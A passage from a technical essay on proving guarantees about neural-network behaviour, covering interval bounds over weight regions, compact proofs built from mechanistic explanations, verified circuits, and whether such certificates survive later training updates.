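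Tighter bounding methods exist, but they need more computation. Language models also contain parts that simple IBP handles badly. Its easiest rule assumes that activation functions never decrease, but several that are common in language models do, and attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. InterContiNet excluded even batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, because its stored averages can change unpredictably during later training.

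SafeAdapt's certificate also depends on listing every dangerous state. This is feasible for a 4-by-4 grid with 16 positions, but not for a language model, where a prompt of 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possibilities. A developer would have to return to sampling and accept a guarantee that holds only on average.

The hardest part may be defining the behaviour to guarantee. A wrong digit label or a fall into a hole in the ice is a clear failure. For refusals, a developer could certify that, for every prompt on a list of dangerous prompts, the first word piece of a refusal outranks every alternative. But the model might begin with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions. Certifying the whole response would require bounds on the scores for every later word piece, for every continuation that some parameter setting in the box could produce. It would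 also require bounds on the score from whatever judge decides whether the response is harmful.

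## Can a mechanistic explanation be turned into a proof?

Certified boxes cover future updates without using any knowledge of how the network works. Another line of research uses such knowledge, but its proofs cover only fixed weights. It began with *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which reverse-engineered small networks and used the findings to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

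### How a compact proof works

A verifier is a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a number that is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues build the explanation into the program. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, pass it in as a separate input $\pi$ and require, in slightly simplified notation,

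$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } \pi.$$

This condition also applies when the explanation $\pi$ is false, so the verifier has to check whatever it uses from $\pi$ against the weights and assume the worst case for anything $\pi$ leaves unspecified. A bad explanation can therefore lead to a low number but never to a false guarantee.

Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a correct but useless lower bound on accuracy. The other runs the network on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes far too long for most tasks. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound well above 0 with much less computation than checking every input. The record of the calculation, together with a mathematical argument that the verifier is always correct, forms a proof.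 Less computation means a shorter proof, hence the name "compact proofs".

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the networks got 99.92% right on average.

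The explanation is mainly that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 40, 39, 39 and 39, about 53% of the attention should go to the 40 and 47% to the three 39s together. The network then outputs 40, provided it copies both numbers about equally strongly.

The team wrote 102 verifiers that use this explanation to different degrees. Five of them show the pattern:

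| Verifier | What it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths for attending, copying and passing the last number straight through | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mostly on the size of the number attended to | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Also a one-component approximation of the attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
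| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper bound on the approximation error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The cubic verifier checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 5, 12, 40, 39, these include 5, 5, 40, 39 and 12, 12, 40, 39, which keep the same largest number and the same last number. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that a network that is right on all such simpler inputs is also right on the original. The verifier takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

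The sub-cubic verifiers save more computation by grouping all numbers well below the largest, then assuming that the network copies each of them as badly as it copies the worst one in the group. The amount of accuracy lost depends on the details. Suppose two parts of a network contribute $y$ and $-y + z$ to the right answer's lead, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. The contributions sum to $z$, so the smallest possible lead is 0. But minimising the parts separately gives $0 + (-10) = -10$, because it uses $y = 0$ in the first part and $y = 10$ in the second.

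The verifier can avoid this by first averaging the second part over $z$, which gives $-y + 0.5$, and moving that average into the first part. The two minimums are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct answer, 0. Without this trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Gross and colleagues knew where to apply it because their reverse engineering had shown which numbers have little effect on each part of the network.

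These guarantees are directly about behaviour. They put an upper bound on how often the network gives a wrong answer across all possible inputs, so they need no allowance for sampling error.

### Small errors that compound

The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter, and Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a major obstacle. Their explanation captures nearly all of the attention pattern, and the strongest component of the matrix of attention scores is about 620 times as large as the second. However, that matrix is the product of four smaller ones, and multiplying them out would take too much computation for the shortest proofs. These proofs instead approximate each of the four and bound how the leftover errors could combine. Because the errors look like noise, with no known structure to rely on, the bound has to allow for the worst possible combination.

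Some invented figures show how much this can matter. In these networks, the part of an attention score that comes only from leftovers is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ products of four entries each. If every leftover entry has size 0.2, each product has size 0.0016.

| | Sum of all products | After the network's usual scaling by $1/\sqrt{32}$ |
|---|---|---|
| All products have the same sign | 52 | 9.3 |
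| Signs are independent and random | about 0.29 | about 0.05 |

In the real networks, the scaled attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by 1.24 on average. An error of 9.3 could make the network attend to the wrong number, while an error of 0.05 would hardly matter. The smaller error is far more plausible, but the verifier has to allow for the larger one.

When Gross and colleagues approximated the component matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, even excellent interpretability research would leave this gap in the proof.

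### When the explanation doesn't fit

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to output the result of doing one after the other. This is the task for which two earlier teams had proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both had missed, and built it into a verifier with three steps:

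1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the right answer's lead over its closest competitor in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, one run covers all 14,400 inputs.
3. Bound how much smaller the lead could be in the real network, and count the inputs on which some lead must remain.

For example, if the idealised lead is 5 and the real one can be at most 3 smaller, the real network must be right.

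Brute force showed that the 100 trained networks had an average accuracy of about 100%. The new verifier ran about three times faster than brute force, but it guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as a network having learned only some of the neurons the explanation requires. Among the 55% of networks with neither of the two known deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network.

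Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound as only weak evidence against it, because whoever translates the explanation into a verifier may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They suggest that causal interventions can do the reverse, giving strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. When they repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network that they knew did not fit that team's explanation, the results still appeared to support it. A finding can therefore pass causal tests and be of no use in a proof.

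This guarantee also concerns the network's behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe a related guarantee about behaviour, in which Yip and colleagues (2024) bound the error of networks that do modular arithmetic.

### Attempts to scale up

People wrote all of these verifiers by hand, for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that uses a crosscoder as the explanation. This crosscoder covers several layers of one model, instead of several versions of a model, and gives them a shared list of features. The proof moves up through the layers, bounding the distance $\varepsilon_l$ between the real activations at layer $l$ and the ones rebuilt from features:

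$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

Here $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, and $\tau_l$ is the new error from using the features to predict what the layer does. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound reaches 1.5 after four layers and about 102 after ten.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In its simplest form, the method uses only the strongest feature at each neuron. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that sets negative values to zero, the true output is 1, but the method computes 3. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a penalty when training crosscoders on a language model with 33 million parameters. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

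The recipe is meant to bound the whole model's loss, which would be a guarantee about behaviour. According to the paper, its bounds for a whole model are still too loose to be informative. It gives informative bounds for single MLP layers, but these limit errors in a layer's activations, not in the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that scaling compact proofs to much larger models, where superposition adds noise, is an open problem.

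One could also change the network to fit the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues (2025) on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, as a step towards larger compact proofs. No published version appears to be available, so it is unclear how well this works or how much accuracy the network loses. If it works, a developer might train a continually learning model to stay close to a verifiable explanation of an old behaviour while it learns a new task. This would resemble existing penalties on feature drift, except that the developer could run a verifier at the end.

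### Circuits with a proof of agreement

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different. They look for a circuit $C$ that gives nearly the same output scores as the full network $G$ when everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require it for every input $z$ in a continuous region $Z$ of small changes to some chosen images:

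$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

To prove this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and give the combined network to an existing verification tool. They remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the tool can still prove agreement. They compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs, producing 100 circuits per dataset with each method:

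| Images | Average components, sampled / proven | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Average time, sampled / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

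The proven circuits all agreed throughout the region and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, which is a reason for caution about ordinary circuit findings. The proofs were slow even for these small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues say current verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

A second guarantee covers every value that the activations outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region, so the result no longer depends on one arbitrary choice of constants. They also prove that some of their searches end with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking agreement. Such a circuit need not be unique. In their toy example, one component alone computes the right output, and so does a pair of other components, but only when both are present.

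All of these guarantees cover only the circuit's agreement with the model, not whether the model is right. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit does too. A guarantee about behaviour would also require a proof that the circuit's outputs are correct.

### Running the verifier again after an update

Each of these results covers one set of weights, but Gross and colleagues prove that their verifiers are correct for any weights in the same architecture. After an update, a developer can therefore run the same verifier on the new weights, and the number it returns is a valid lower limit on the new model's accuracy. If the verifier returned 95% before the update and returns 93% afterwards, the developer has a new after-the-fact certificate for 93%.

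In the number task, the verifier needs no stored examples, only the weights and a definition of the inputs ("every sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63"). That would be an advantage for a continual learner that has lost its old data. But few practical tasks have such a definition, and nobody can write one for "dangerous requests".

If the bound falls to 0% instead, the old proof no longer works, but the behaviour may be intact. In the earlier toy chatbot, for example, training rotated the feature directions and the readout together without changing any output. A verifier that builds an idealised model from the old danger direction and compares it with the new model weight by weight would find large differences and could guarantee nothing. The developer would have to update the explanation or test the behaviour another way to find out whether it had survived.

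None of these papers trains a network further and then reruns the verifier. The closest evidence comes from networks trained with different random seeds. Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network, yet the cubic verifier guaranteed an average accuracy of about 95% across all 151, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Wu and colleagues' verifier guaranteed nothing for about half of their networks, although nearly all of the networks' answers were right. Some of these networks may have learned the task less well, since those with one of the two known deviations also had a higher loss. Mechanisms may differ more between separate training runs than they would before and after a small update. But all of those runs used the same task, whereas an update may favour a different mechanism.

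A proof that the circuit and the model agree closely could help show that a behaviour survives an update, if the circuit's own weights stay frozen. Suppose the circuit's scores were within 0.5 of the old model's throughout a region, and the developer proves that they are also within 0.5 of the new model's. No score in that region can then differ by more than 1 between the two models, so any answer that led by more than 2 in the old model still has the highest score in the new one. However, the developer could join the old and new models and verify their agreement directly, without the circuit. The circuit would help only if its smaller size made the proofs easier.

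### Covering a whole region of weights

In principle, an explanation could also tighten a guarantee given before an update. The papers above don't attempt this, so what follows is a proposal. In the earlier network with two adjustable weights, the right answer scored $w_2 h$ and the wrong one scored $h$. Interval bound propagation bounded these scores separately and guaranteed a lead of only 0.24 when each weight could move by 0.2. Now suppose an explanation points out that both scores depend on the same hidden value. The verifier can confirm this from the network's structure and bound the lead itself:

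$$w_2 h - h = (w_2 - 1)\,h \ge 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64.$$

That is the true minimum. If each weight can move by $r$, the same argument guarantees a lead of $(1 - r)^2$ for any $r$ below 1, whereas interval bounds stopped giving a guarantee at about $r = 0.27$.

General verification tools can find a relation this simple without any help from interpretability. An explanation would be worth the trouble only if it revealed structure that those tools miss, such as the symmetry that allowed Wu and colleagues to check 14,400 inputs with one run. Their verifier also suggests how to extend the method to a region $T$ of permitted weights. The idealised network stays the same when the real weights change, so its lead $m(x)$ on each input needs calculating only once. The real network is then right on input $x$ at every setting in the region if

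$$m(x) > \max_{\theta' \in T} d(\theta', x),$$

where $d(\theta', x)$ bounds how much smaller the lead could be with weights $\theta'$. With an idealised lead of 5 and a current $d$ of 3, the region could include any weights that raise $d$ by less than 2.

The hard part is bounding $d$ over the whole region. The explanation describes the old mechanism but not how training will change the weights, so every permitted weight change adds another structureless error. The verifier would have to allow for all these changes pushing the output in the same harmful direction, as interval bounds do. An explanation may therefore help more with checking many inputs than with permitting large updates.

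### Typical errors instead of worst-case errors

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case. A heuristic argument is based on the assumption that errors are unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. In the attention example, the estimated error would be about 0.05, rather than the worst-case 9.3. Such estimates might stay informative in networks far too large for compact proofs.

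The estimate could be wrong because nobody has shown that the errors are unrelated. Researchers call them structureless because they have found no structure, but even a fairly weak pattern would invalidate the estimate. If 55% of the 32,768 products had one sign and 45% the other, the scaled error would be about 0.93, which is 18 times the typical value and close to the average difference of 1.24 between neighbouring numbers. Training also selects weights for their joint effect on the loss, which is a reason to expect some of the errors to be related.

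Continual learning makes this objection stronger, because an update can create a pattern that was absent when the researchers made their estimate. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning could move weights in sensitive directions that random changes would almost always miss. A developer could repeat the estimate with the new weights after every update. But a heuristic guarantee given before the update would have to assume that future training will not line the errors up, which is what someone choosing training data to break the behaviour would try to do.
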